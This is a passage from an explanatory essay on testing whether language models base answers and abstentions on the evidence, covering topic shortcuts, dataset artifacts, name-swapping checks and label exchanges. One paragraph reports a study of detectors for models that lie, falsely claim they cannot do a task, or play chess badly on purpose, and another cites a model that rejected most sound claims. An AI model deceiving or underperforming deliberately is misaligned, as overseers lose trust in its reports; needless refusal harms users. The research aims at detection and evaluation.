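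Asking a model what is missing shows whether its refusal has a sound basis. A version of Abstain-R1 trained only by reinforcement learning declined almost as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 itself, but it identified the problem in only 13 percent of those cases, compared with 81 percent for Abstain-R1. Liang and colleagues include contradictory conditions among their reasons for abstaining, but the model still has to answer "I don't know", so readers can't tell from the answer whether the information was contradictory or missing.

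### How a model can pass without reading the evidence

A model can easily use a record's topic to guess the right label. The table describes 400 invented records, 100 on each of four topics. Its last column shows the answer of a model that looks only at the topic and picks the most common label for it.

| Topic | Increases | Decreases | Mixed | Insufficient evidence | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
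| Minimum wages and jobs | 5 | 10 | 80 | 5 | Mixed |
| Tutoring and test scores | 85 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Increases |
| Smoking bans and heart attacks | 5 | 80 | 5 | 10 | Decreases |
| Four-day weeks and output | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | Insufficient evidence |

On a random split, every topic appears in both training and testing. The model gets about 330 out of 400 right, or 82.5 percent, and its F1 score is above 0.8 for every label. Even macro-F1, which drops when a model ignores a rare label, does not show that this model never uses the evidence.

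Suppose the researchers hold out all the minimum-wage records. The model then has no label to associate with the topic and falls back on something it learned elsewhere. If it always answers "increases" or always answers "insufficient evidence", it gets 5 percent of the records right. If it always answers "decreases", it gets 10 percent right.

Holding out minimum wages also removes 80 of the 95 mixed records from training, so a model that does read the evidence might fail only because it saw too few examples of the mixed label. Making each label equally common within every topic fixes this. A model that uses only the topic then gets 25 percent right, even on a random split. Holding out a topic tests whether a model that scores higher can also do so on new topics.

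Deleting text can leave clues that a question is unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* makes some maths problems unanswerable by removing everything before the final question, so a model could learn to abstain whenever a problem is unusually short. Training a simple classifier on length and wording alone can test for such clues. If the classifier can separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so can the language model. Thakur and colleagues chose the question-writing model whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording. They also dropped questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which could reveal that the answer came after the documentation.

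In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasoning on 400 school maths problems with their reasoning on copies with key information deleted. They collected 102 phrases typical of reasoning on the incomplete problems, such as "without the details", and had a program stop the model when these phrases became unusually frequent. The method also worked on other maths and science problems, but the gains were largest in maths, where the phrases came from.

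A model may also learn how often to use a label instead of when to use it. Comparing its answers on a test with 10 percent mixed records and a test with 50 percent reveals this, because only a model that bases its answers on the evidence will use the label more often in the second test.

A test on a new topic needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones to detect a general rise in refusal. The problem can be extreme, as in Yin's control, where a model trained on scrambled pairs rejected 91 percent of sound claims.

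For a comparison from lie detection, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), an August report on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes training Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than prompting. Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did. For example, a detector trained on models' false claims that they couldn't do one task also worked when models played chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The labels were noisy, which may explain part of the failure. A model trained to spot mixed evidence could similarly learn to look for phrases like "results varied" and miss a conflict between two plainly worded tables.

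### Changing the evidence and checking the answer

A more direct test is to alter the evidence and see whether the answer changes as it should. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing the names in a question and its evidence with invented ones. The system makes three altered copies, has the model answer each, translates the names back and compares the results with the original answer. It gives the original answer if at least two of the three agree with it, and otherwise abstains.

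One question was which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The only relevant information in the passage was that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger". When invented names replaced Bale's, it gave that answer only once and twice found no information, so the system abstained. Repeating the original question would not have helped, because the model answered "winger" all five times.

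GPT-5.1's answers followed the change of names 80 percent of the time when the passage supported the answer and 22 percent of the time when it didn't. When the names were reworded but not replaced, the figures were 81 and 80 percent, so a model's consistency across paraphrases is almost useless for telling whether it is using the evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues also selected 200 unanswerable questions on which repeated answers agreed and a separate check rated the evidence as sufficient. Twin Worlds abstained on 71 percent of these, compared with 9 percent for the method based on repeated answers and 11 percent for the evidence check. The selection guaranteed that those two methods would do badly, and the set contained no answerable questions. In a broader test, also with only unanswerable questions, GPT-5.1 abstained on 70 percent with Twin Worlds and 5 percent with an ordinary prompt.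 With Twin Worlds, it abstained on only 0.3 percent of questions in HotpotQA, where most questions have an answer, so the method doesn't simply make models refuse more.

Replacing names is less effective for directional labels. If a record no longer mentions New Jersey or Card and Krueger, a model can't easily recall their study. But a model that assumes minimum wages always reduce employment will answer "decreases" for every copy and pass, because its answer contains no name that could change. A better test for such questions would exchange the gains and losses in the record:

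| Employment findings in the record | Original label | Label after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Only losses | Decreases | Increases |
| Only gains | Increases | Decreases |
| Losses in some markets and gains in others | Mixed | Mixed |
| None | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

A model that always answers "decreases" fails the first two rows. A model that answers "mixed" whenever the words "minimum wage" appear passes the third row but fails once someone deletes the losses and leaves only the gains.
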